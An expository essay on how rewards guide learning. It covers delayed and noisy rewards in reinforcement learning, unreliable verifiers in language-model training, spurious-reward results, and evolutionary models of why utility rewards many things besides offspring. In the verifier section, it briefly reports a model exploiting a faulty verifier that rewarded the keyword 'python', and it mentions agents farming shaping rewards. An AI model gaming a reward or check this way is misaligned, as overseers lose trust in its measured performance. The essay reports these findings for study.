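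A standard improvement is to keep a fading record of recent actions and to update all of them when the reward comes. If the record fades by 10 per cent per step, an action 50 steps before the reward gets about half a per cent as much credit as the most recent action.

Whole-episode estimates don't have this bias, but they have high variance because each total includes everything else that happened. Suppose an early choice is worth 1 point on average and its own outcome has a variance of 1. By the two-group formula, the agent needs about 16 tries of each option to notice the difference. If 24 unrelated events follow, each adding a variance of 1, it needs about 390. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that uncertainty at one late step makes the estimates for many earlier situations noisier. Going back from that step, the number of affected situations grows exponentially until nearly all of them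 are affected, and then in proportion to the delay.

Their remedy is to give the reward earlier. They train a neural network with a memory to predict, at each step, the episode's total reward from what has happened so far. Whenever the prediction changes, the agent gets the change as an immediate reward. If finding a bee tree raises the predicted total from 20 to 70, the agent gets 50 points on finding it. At the end, the agent gets a correction for any prediction error, which keeps the episode's total reward and the best policy unchanged.

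The paper compares this to a business that repairs and sells watches. The owner wants to know whether one brand is worth repairing, but the cost of delivery depends on the weather. If she can tell from past deliveries how much bad weather adds to the cost, she can subtract that amount and judge the brand from far fewer sales.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on small tasks with delayed rewards. In one, an agent has 20 moves on a grid. With the correct first two moves, it loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 points immediately. The method's speed advantage over the alternatives on this task grew exponentially with the delay. But the researchers designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods, and the results on 52 Atari video games were less dramatic. The method's final score was higher than a standard algorithm's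 in 29 games and lower in 23, a margin that chance could easily produce. The gains were largest in four games that the researchers had chosen for their long delays.

The method depends on being able to work out what each step contributed from the totals of many episodes. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total. Finding the prices of 20 items takes at least 20 different baskets, and two items can't be priced separately if everyone always buys them together.

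How much an agent can learn from one score per episode therefore depends on how the score combines the steps. If the final score in the 20-choice example were the number of correct choices, an agent could change one choice at a time, see whether the score rose or fell, and know the whole sequence after 21 episodes. It would get feedback as often as the agent that needs a million episodes. Fitness combines steps in both ways, since a good meal slightly improves an animal's prospects and one encounter with a leopard can cancel everything it did before.

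### Rewards that are sometimes wrong

Now suppose the reward is prompt and frequent, but noise flips it at random with probability e, so that a success scores 0 or a failure scores 1. This multiplies the difference between two actions' observed success rates by 1 − 2e. For example, if one action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, flipping 40 per cent of the rewards changes the observed rates to 52 and 50 per cent, so the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 2.

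The sample needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so noise multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2e)². This factor is about 1.6 when e is 0.1, 6 when e is 0.3, and 25 when e is 0.4. In this example, a factor of 25 raises the number of tries of each action from about 390 to about 9,800. When e is 0.5, the reward no longer depends on the action, so no sample is large enough.

In a simple choice between two actions, the agent can deal with such errors by trying each action many times and averaging the rewards, since the better action still has the higher average. But averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from one try to the next. If a set of scales always adds a kilogram, the average of a thousand weighings will still be a kilogram too high.

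Random flips can also cause this second kind of error. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task, which ends the episode, and 0 for every step it spends wandering. If 40 per cent of these rewards are flipped, finishing at once earns 0.6 points on average and wandering for ten steps earns 4, so the agent would learn to wander even if it averaged the rewards perfectly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) gives a correction for this. If the agent knows how often errors occur, it can replace each reward it sees with a substitute whose average equals the true reward. If 40 per cent of rewards are flipped, it should count every 1 as 3 and every 0 as −2. A true success then averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and a true failure averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so wandering again earns nothing on average.

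The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information. The substitute rewards jump between 3 and −2, so the agent still needs a lot of experience to average out the noise. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, which grows by the same factor of 25 in this case.

The researchers tested the correction on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 200. The noise changed some of these points to −1. If it changed 70 per cent of them, an average step would be worth −0.4, and the agent would earn the most by letting the pole fall. At a noise setting of 0.7, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, scored 56.6 with the noisy rewards and 177.6 with the correction. When the researchers averaged the noisy rewards without correcting them, the agents generally failed to find the best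 policy.

The agent usually has to estimate the error rates as well. Wang and colleagues do this by taking a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, which works only if the true reward is the same each time. With estimated rates, scores in five Atari games improved by 81 per cent on average at a noise setting of 0.3, but the score in one of them, Seaquest, fell from 409 to 262. The approach also assumes that errors follow fixed rates, and no method can guarantee success without some assumption about the errors.

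### Language models with unreliable verifiers

Verifiers for language models accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Gupta and Joshi summarise a verifier's quality as J, which is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates. If verdicts are flipped at random with probability e, J equals 1 − 2e, the same factor as before. In theory, a model learns more slowly as J falls toward zero, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse below it.

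Some models learn well even with a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions while training the model Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. J was only 0.2, so an average update would be about a fifth of its normal size, but this matters less if training lasts long enough for the model to make most of its gains anyway. When half the rewards were flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

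Other results are less reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30 per cent flips, even though J is 0.4 there and the theory predicts only slower learning. In separate experiments with a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit whole groups of answers or individual ones. When researchers flipped the rewards of up to 15 per cent of groups, the model's best result stayed within 2 points of the result without noise. Flipping the rewards of 10 per cent of individual answers lowered the best result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because individual errors create differences in reward between answers that are equally right or wrong. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so the model learns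 nothing from it. Flipping each reward with a 10 per cent chance gives at least one wrong answer an undeserved reward 57 per cent of the time.

Real verifiers' mistakes are often systematic. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 answers that a verifier had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct. Repairing this kind of error raised one model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. Systematic errors do far more damage when a model can exploit them to earn more reward. In one controlled experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent when a verifier wrongly rewarded answers for containing the keyword "python".

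Corrections like the one Wang and colleagues proposed help when the errors fit their assumptions. One of them estimates how often the verifier rejects right answers by having a second, smaller model recheck about a tenth of the rejections. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors and added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. A model is most likely to give a wrong answer that matches such a key on the questions where the key is wrong, so a single error rate for all questions doesn't describe the problem.

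### When random rewards seem to work

A model can improve even when its rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models in the same family also improved when the reward depended only on the format of the answer, and even when it favoured incorrect answers.

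The models can't have learned any mathematics from a random reward, so the training must have improved their results by making them use an existing ability more often. Researchers disagree about which ability that was. Shao and colleagues point to a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. They think the training algorithm strengthened this habit through clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer.

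Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of them word for word, or close to it, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 per cent. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Memory probably explains much of the result on the older problems, but may not explain all of it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are, and Gupta and Joshi note that the paper also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

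The clearest evidence that such gains draw on existing ability comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). The experimenters trained a version of OLMo-2, an openly available model, on random fragments of text instead of maths problems. They kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, and assigned rewards by coin toss. After 500 training steps, the model's accuracy on real maths problems had risen from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Training on the random text without the instruction produced a sharply different result. Neither the random text nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so training must only have pushed the model toward using an ability it already had.

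Similarly, the laboratory monkeys that quickly learned to fear snakes had inherited most of what they needed. Fast improvement on a poor reward is therefore weak evidence that the learner learned anything from the reward. A better test compares the reward with a random one, on several families of models and on problems written after the models were trained. Few studies do this. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

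## Why would evolution reward many things and not offspring alone?

Robson argues that people have too few children to learn from, which explains why a forager needs rewards that come sooner. But a forager can also reason, so if she wanted only descendants, like Yudkowsky's reproductive reasoner, she could work out that she must eat, even if she didn't enjoy it. It is not obvious why selection also made people like food, sex and status.

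*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) argues that an agent rewarded only for offspring would need an accurate understanding of how the world works, which selection can't easily supply. Selection can easily make people like carrots a little more or a little less. People who like carrots the right amount leave more descendants, however complicated the effects of carrots on health are. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does to the body would take trial and error over a vastly larger range of designs.

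An inherited utility function also has to work with local information that selection is too slow to use, such as whether there are animals to hunt in the next valley this week. Economists often describe evolution as a designer who chooses this function, by which they mean only that the utility functions that lead to the most offspring become common.

### A model of one choice

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a meal with a jealous rival nearby. The agent succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities can vary from one occasion to the next.

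The agent can't observe p or q. It gets a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q, and must use the same rule φ to turn each signal into an estimate. If its signals about the meal are reliable and its signals about going hungry are worthless, it should trust the first and ignore the second, but it doesn't inherit the knowledge of which signals are reliable.

Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting also gives a utility of y, whatever happens afterward. We can think of y as the pleasure of eating, or an inherited reward for the act itself. The agent accepts when

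y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

The agent then accepts whenever the estimated advantage of accepting, δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q), is above −y. If y is 0.2, for example, it will eat even when it estimates that eating lowers its chance of success by 19 percentage points.

Proposition 1 of the paper says which y gives the highest chance of success:

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent is exactly undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. If accepting were better, a slightly larger y would make the agent accept and raise its success, and if accepting were worse, a slightly smaller y would help. The proof assumes that the true average advantage of accepting never falls as the agent's estimate of it rises.

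An agent that fully understood its situation would be undecided only when the two options were equally good given what it could observe, so its best y is zero. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that such an agent would do strictly better with a utility for descendants alone than with one that also rewarded eating or sex. Any extra reward would make it accept some options it had correctly judged to be bad.

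One of their examples shows how a reward can help an agent that understands less. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is an unrelated random number between 0 and 1. The agent treats both signals as accurate. Without a reward for eating, it eats only when p is higher than the random number. When p is 0.5, eating is the right choice, but the agent doesn't eat half the time.

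With a reward of y, the agent is undecided when the random number equals p + y. The random number can't exceed 1, so in these cases p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − y, and its average is (1 − y)/2. Proposition 1 requires this average to equal q, which is 1/3, so the best y is also 1/3.

With no reward for eating, the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and with the best reward it succeeds 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew q was 1/3 and cared only about success would eat whenever p was above 1/3, and would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The best reward therefore recovers a little under half of what the agent loses by not knowing q.

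A different φ would not help an agent without the reward. If higher signals always lead to higher estimates, such an agent chooses the option with the higher signal. The best reward also depends on the situation. With the rule in this example, the best reward is 1 − 2q, which is zero only when q is one half.

### Why rewards correct close decisions

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that the pleasure of an act should reflect only the part of its contribution to fitness that the agent fails to take into account. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, courtship doesn't need to be enjoyable. The agent's errors also matter only when a decision is close, because a small change in the reward can't affect other decisions.

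An agent may therefore need encouragement to do something it already overrates on average. Suppose that when the agent estimates the advantage of eating at δ, the true average advantage is 0.1 + 0.5δ. A typical estimate of 0.4 is too high, since the true average is 0.3. But when the agent's estimate is −0.2, the true average is zero, so the agent is too pessimistic when the choice is close, and the best y is 0.2.

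If the agent's estimates were less informative, so that the true advantage were 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, which is enough to override any estimate because δ can't fall below −1. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking. We can hold our eyes open for a few seconds, but the urge to blink soon becomes too strong to resist, and we rarely have good information that not blinking would be wise.

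An agent can benefit from a distaste for one option even if its estimates of both options are right on average. In another of the paper's examples, food is usually almost worthless and occasionally excellent, with an average p of 1/4. Rejecting it always gives a q of 1/4, but the agent's signal about q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The agent is therefore undecided only when p is at most 1/2, which excludes excellent food. The remaining food has an average p of about 0.18, which is less than q, so a mild distaste for eating would improve the agent's choices.

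Similar reasoning may explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snake bite, and safe crossings give no warning of the danger. Suppose also that eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but survivors learn to stop eating that kind. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe learns nothing from surviving, and has about a 63 per cent chance of dying over 1,000 crossings. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes.

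### Temptation

So far, y has been the same whenever the agent eats. But deciding whether to hunt for meat is a different problem from deciding whether to eat meat that is already there. A hunter may know the dangers of today's hunt well but know much less about whether he can safely skip a meal, because a famine could come next year even after many good years. With a strong liking for meat, he would go on hunts that he rightly thinks are too dangerous, and with a weak one, he might leave food that he ought to eat.

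Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can do better by also attaching a utility, z, to leaving a salient option, one that reliably stimulates the senses. Suppose q is 1/2 and the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. The value of p ranges from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt and from 3/8 to 3/4 for the meat at hand, and the agent observes both values exactly. The average p is the same for both options, but knowing p is more useful for the hunt because it varies more there. The best push toward accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the meat at hand. A pleasure of 1/8 from eating and a penalty of 1/4 for leaving visible meat produce both.

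The hunter is now worse off if he sees the meat and leaves it than if he had never seen it, which resembles temptation. People put a bowl of cashews away before dinner, and a dieter who is certain to order salad may still prefer not to sit in a steakhouse. Impatience doesn't easily explain these choices, because the whole episode can last only a few minutes.

The same model can produce the opposite of temptation. If both the hunt and the meat at hand are bad ideas on average, selection can favour a bonus for refusing what is visible. Samuelson and Swinkels expect temptation to be more common because they think people usually know more about how to get things than about the benefits of having them. Their explanation is plausible, but they support it mainly with introspection.

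### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe the problem as one between a principal and an agent, like an employer and an employee who know different things. The history of selection carries information about lasting features of the world, such as the value of fatty food, while the individual has information about local conditions. An employer could tell the employee what he knows, but here the inherited information can affect the individual only through what she wants.

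Suppose the best amount for a forager to eat is uncertain, and fitness falls with the square of her distance from it. Inherited information points to 10 units and her local information points to 6. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the best choice is the weighted average, 9. A forager who cared only about offspring would go by her local information and eat 6. But suppose she also dislikes departing from 10, by three times the square of the difference. For an amount x, she then maximises

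−(x − 6)² − 3(x − 10)²

She eats 9 units without knowing why that is best. In general, the weight on the extra term is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the inherited information's share of the total precision. Here λ is 3/4, so the weight is 3.

Rayo and Robson prove that a utility function of this kind, which adds a term for the act to the number of offspring, can always produce the best choice given both sources of information, while a utility for offspring alone generally can't. This result is stronger than Proposition 1, which describes the best reward for an agent that may still make many avoidable mistakes, but it needs stronger assumptions. These include that the individual interprets her local information correctly and that a change in the state of the world which favours more of one activity favours more of them all.

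Their illustration is a hike across Baffin Island, where rivers are a greater total danger than polar bears because hikers meet far more of them. Hikers still worry more about bears. An inherited fear of large carnivores can be strong because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But there are often good reasons to cross a river, and only the hiker can see how deep it is.

The model also suggests why a desire for offspring can be weak compared with other desires. The relative weight of this desire falls as inherited information becomes more precise than local information. The weights on all these desires would reflect what our ancestors knew, so they would not change when someone learns about contraception or Hamilton's rule.

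Rayo and Robson also apply the model to the laboratory monkeys that learned to fear snakes, but not flowers, from other monkeys' reactions. In their example, one animal adjusts its own action after seeing what another does, and it adjusts more when inherited information is more precise, as it presumably is for snakes. But the adjustment is always at least half the change in the other animal's action, so the example predicts that monkeys would also learn to fear flowers considerably.

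### When the reward changes after the choice

These models treat an act's utility as fixed once the agent has inherited it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, ask why the utility that guides a choice often differs from the utility people experience afterward. They cite a study by Schkade and Kahneman in which people expected to be happier in California, but those who lived there were no happier than anyone else.

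Their explanation starts from two limits on the brain. Utility has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't reliably detect very small differences in it. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and a person can't detect differences below 0.01. If the scale is spread evenly over outcomes from 0 to 1,000, she can't tell apart two outcomes that differ by less than 10. If it covers only outcomes from 490 to 510, she can detect differences as small as 0.2. The scale is therefore most useful when it is concentrated on the outcomes she is likely to face, which change over her life.

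In the model, a person makes one choice now and another later. As the smallest difference she can detect shrinks toward zero, the best utility function becomes a threshold, where utility is 0 below it and 1 above it. Suppose the best choices bring an average of 10 units of fitness in each period. When she makes the first choice, the threshold is a total of 20. If she then gets lucky and gains 13 units in the first period, the threshold rises to 23, the total she can now expect. If the second period brings 9, her total is 22. She would have given that outcome a utility of 1 when she made the first choice, but she now experiences 0. If the periods had instead brought 7 and 11, the threshold would have fallen to 17 after the first period, and she would have been unexpectedly happy with her total of 18.

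Robson and Samuelson show that foreseeing the adjustment can remove her reason to choose well. In one version of the model, every first choice leads to an expected utility of one half after the threshold moves, so someone who knew this would have no reason to prefer one first choice to another.

This suggests that even a single general fitness signal would have to be rescaled as circumstances changed, so the same level of fitness could feel good one year and bad the next. But it doesn't explain why there are many rewards, because in the model, utility can depend directly on fitness or on something like food or status that has long been correlated with it.

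### Is pleasure unrelated to fitness?

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept in general terms that utility fills the gap between the true value of acts and our predictions of it. If people tend to underestimate the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones, filling that gap will make good acts pleasant and bad acts unpleasant. Korb and Brumley therefore reject the conclusion, which they attribute to the economists, that if rewards only correct errors, how much we enjoy an act has nothing to do with how much it helps us reproduce.

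This is correct, but it doesn't contradict Samuelson and Swinkels. They write that an option with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and that our powerful urge to flee dangerous animals is therefore no surprise. They claim that the relationship is imperfect and depends on the agent's information.

Korb and Brumley also ran a simulation on a 41-by-41 grid. Each agent inherited a utility for one of two acts, and its probability of reproducing depended on which act it chose. Across agents, the average correlation between utility and number of offspring was −0.0125 in one setting, about zero in another and 0.012 in a third. The first and third are statistically distinguishable from zero but account for less than 0.02% of the variation. The correlations also compare agents that differ in how much they like the same act, whereas the dispute is about whether better acts are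 more enjoyable.

A more serious problem is that p and q stayed the same throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had already noted that this case is trivial, because selection can reward the better act. Any sufficiently large reward works, because no close decisions arise in which it could be too large. This probably explains why average utility rose to 0.74 in one setting even though the agents' predictions were accurate and left no gap to fill.

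Like Yudkowsky, Korb and Brumley think that reward came before foresight. They add that the earliest feelings must have favoured acts that helped reproduction. They acknowledge that this is speculative, but it fits the model well. An agent that can't predict anything always has a δ of zero, so it needs only a positive y for acts that help on average and a negative y for acts that harm.

### What the models take for granted

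In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen makes a related criticism of Robson's earlier work. Robson says that preferences evolved before rationality, yet his animals keep a running total of the payoffs from each option. A simpler animal might repeat an option if the last result was satisfying and otherwise switch, and it could keep switching forever even with the right utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent likewise starts with a desire to reproduce and an ability to estimate its chances of doing so, so their model explains what selection would add to such an agent but not how the agent arose.

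Vromen also objects to Robson's comparison of animals that have a utility function with automatons whose genes dictate every choice. Robson argues that utilities take less information to specify, because 100 bundles of goods need only 100 utilities, whereas an automaton would need an instruction for each of 4,950 pairs. Vromen replies that nobody has shown that automatons must store their choices in pairs, or that our ancestors ever competed with them. He thinks a more likely alternative is a set of specialised mechanisms, of the kind Cosmides and Tooby propose, in which feeling and judgement are not separate.

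Such mechanisms would weaken Samuelson and Swinkels's argument without refuting it. An agent with one rule for judging food and another for judging danger would make fewer errors, so it would need smaller corrections. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but they need only assume that people have fewer rules than kinds of situation, which is hard to doubt.

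It is much harder to tell whether the theory explains any particular desire. Samuelson and Swinkels infer that people understand the world imperfectly because people enjoy things other than having descendants, so that enjoyment can't also be independent evidence for the theory. The theory's predictions are also flexible. Poorer information usually calls for a stronger push, but in one of their examples the agent needs a push only in the situation where its information is better. A real test would have to measure separately how badly people misjudge various acts when the decision is close and how much they want to do them.

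## What rewards emerge when reward functions are evolved in simulation?

In a simulation, researchers decide how an agent learns, what it can sense and how long it lives. Because they know these limits exactly, they can search for the inherited reward that suits the agent best, which nobody can do for people.

Written out in full, Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward function is

R*_A = arg max over R in S_A of E_{M∼P} [ E[ F(h) | A, R, M ] ]

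Here A is a particular learner, S_A is the set of reward functions it could have, and M is a world drawn from a range P. As before, F(h) is the fitness of a life h. The subscript A matters because two learners in the same worlds may need different rewards.

Singh and colleagues require S_A to include a reward that counts fitness as it comes in, such as 1 point for each birth and 0 for everything else. By definition, the best reward function in S_A is therefore at least as good as counting fitness, and it is better whenever another reward in S_A would lead this learner to more fitness over its whole life.

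### Thirst, boxes and worms

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put agents that learned by Q-learning on a six-by-six grid with four rooms, each for a life of 75,000 steps. One corner had food and another had water, and their positions changed only between lives. An agent gained one unit of fitness each time it ate. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent at each step.

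The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row had the most influence. Thirst reduced the agent's reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although the fitness measure did not include thirst. A drink prevented thirst for ten steps on average, which avoided a loss of about 0.4 points, not much less than the reward for a meal. The higher reward for a meal when thirst returned at once probably means little, since the agent couldn't choose when to become thirsty.

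Every reward function that beat the best fitness-counting one penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agents drank when they should have been eating.

A penalty for thirst lets the agent learn the value of drinking when it drinks, rather than only after it has also crossed the grid and eaten. The reward encodes that drinking helps, which is true in every lifetime, but the agent still has to learn where the food and water are in its own.

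The small losses in the top row also helped the agents explore. An agent's estimates started close to zero, so after it tried an action and lost 0.05, any untried action looked better. A reward that was positive for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suggest it lacked this effect. Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best, but here it seems to have greatly changed what the agents learned.

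In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes. Normally, a closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness during that time. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent less for opening a box (−0.01) than at other times while hungry (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned about boxes when food appeared. Agents whose reward just counted fitness had to start learning then.

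Agents with the best reward also had a better routine. They ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas agents with the fitness-counting reward mostly waited beside one. Running was better because an open box took ten steps on average to close and refill, and the other box was usually fewer steps away.

Singh and colleagues added a third experiment in 2010, in which a bird looked for worms in three corridors. After the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird could see it only by going there. The bird planned ahead using a model that made predictions from its current observations alone, and the bird had no memory of which corridors it had already checked.

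When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random ate about 61 worms. The best reward function added a bonus for any action the bird had not taken recently in the same place, and with it the bird ate about 409. In that function, the reward for a meal was only about a seventh of the largest possible novelty bonus, although fitness depended only on meals.

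The reward only partly made up for the bird's inability to remember where it had looked. With that memory, the bird could have found a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,100 in a lifetime, without needing a novelty bonus.

Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar claim about agents that understand their world imperfectly, and these experiments demonstrate it in learners with specific defects. Like these defects, a short life limits what an agent can learn. If the agents with the boxes had lived long enough in an unchanging world, they would eventually have learned the best behaviour from a reward that counted fitness. But an animal's fitness also depends on how it behaves while it is still learning.

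The researchers strongly influenced these results. They chose thirst, the state of the boxes and the time since an action as the possible inputs to the reward function, so the search could only discover how much weight to give each.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward for something other than the goal is risky. If a designer gives an agent a point for every step toward water but deducts nothing for steps away from it, the agent can earn points forever by stepping back and forth.

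In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without this danger, using a method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential is higher near water, the agent gains by approaching the water and loses by walking away.

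These extra rewards mostly cancel when added up. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second comes a step later, so it is discounted by γ and contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) in the first. Over a long life almost everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

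Shaping can greatly speed up learning if the potentials are roughly right. But Eric Wiewiora later proved that, for a learner such as Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting with different estimates, which experience gradually replaces. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for opening boxes might have faded during the 10,000 steps without food. Shaping could not have freed the bird either, because under its faulty model the best plan for getting worms left it stuck, and shaping would not have changed which plan was best.

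The rewards that Singh and colleagues found can help in such cases because they change the problem the agent is solving, but for the same reason they carry no guarantee. For example, if the worms stopped moving, the bird would still have a strong incentive to keep visiting the other corridors.

### Letting the rewards evolve

Singh and colleagues listed candidate reward functions and tested them, without simulating evolution. That approach becomes impractical when a reward can depend on many things. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which treats each reward function as a small computer program, keeps the programs whose learners do best, and varies them to produce new ones.

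Niekum used the world with food and water. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward beat the best of the 3,240 on the original list, since evolution could choose values that weren't on it. The best evolved reward did slightly better still when the programs could also use the agent's position. Giving the programs up to four irrelevant inputs, which were random numbers, slowed progress relatively little. These were early results in one tiny world, but they suggest that a search can find some of the relevant inputs without a researcher picking them out.

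David Ackley and Michael Littman had already run evolution without a fitness score in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. Agents that found enough food reproduced, and the agents' behavior determined the birth and death rates.

Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's moves and changed through learning. If the rating rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if the rating fell, less likely. The reward was therefore the change in the evaluation network's rating. Summed over a whole life, these changes would cancel out, as shaping rewards do, but the agent learned only from the most recent one.

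Ackley and Littman compared populations that used both learning and evolution with populations that used only one, and with agents that had fixed random networks or just wandered. Populations with both survived by far the longest. Learning alone did better than evolution alone.

They published no statistical tests and few of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any that lasted 2,000 steps. These are the average survival times of populations with neural networks:

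| Population | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Populations with both learning and evolution still lasted longest, but only about 60 steps longer than those with learning alone. Evolution by itself did worse than moving at random, which suggests that 2,000 steps is too short for selection to achieve much. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo got a larger effect by replacing the networks with short ordered lists of soft if-then rules. Populations with both learning and evolution then lasted 1,277 steps, and those with learning alone lasted 1,149. The new study therefore supports the original finding that the combination does best, but it is a poor test of what evolution does to an inherited reward over many generations.

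### How a good instinct can protect a bad reward

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for far longer, well past three million steps, and tried to explain why it survived so long and eventually died out.

They attribute part of the survival to the Baldwin effect, in which learning guides which behaviors become innate. Suppose agents inherit a high rating for plants but no tendency to approach them. Each agent has to learn to approach them, and some starve before they do. An agent born with a slight tendency to approach plants learns sooner and leaves more offspring. Over many generations, the tendency can become so strong that newborn agents go straight to plants, even though no agent passes on what it learned.

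Ackley and Littman attribute the extinction partly to an effect they call shielding, in which a well-adapted action network can protect a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. Once agents approach plants from birth, they eat well whether or not they inherit a high rating for plants. A mutation that lowers the rating then does little immediate harm, so selection no longer removes it reliably.

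The bad rating can still do damage later. An agent that instinctively walks to plants but gets a negative reward each time it arrives will slowly learn to stay away. Selection against the rating is weak when agents usually die before learning this, but if they begin to live longer or learn faster, the inherited rating can make them unlearn a useful instinct. Ackley and Littman's account covers a single population, so it shows that shielding can contribute to an extinction but not how often it does.

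Learning can also work against evolution when the inherited reward leaves something out. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. With a reward based only on energy, the agents learned to lose interest in mating, presumably because it brought them no energy. The researchers fixed this by adding an always-positive reward for mating, which they compared to an orgasm. With this reward, learning kept populations alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

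Evolution can also help a learner without changing its reward. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the initial connections of neural networks. They trained each network briefly, selected the best performers, and gave the offspring mutated copies of the connections the parents had before training.

One task was to learn the attributes of plants and animals. An unevolved network needed about 1,597 rounds of training to reach the target, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Selection had made the networks faster at learning the task, but no better at it before training began.

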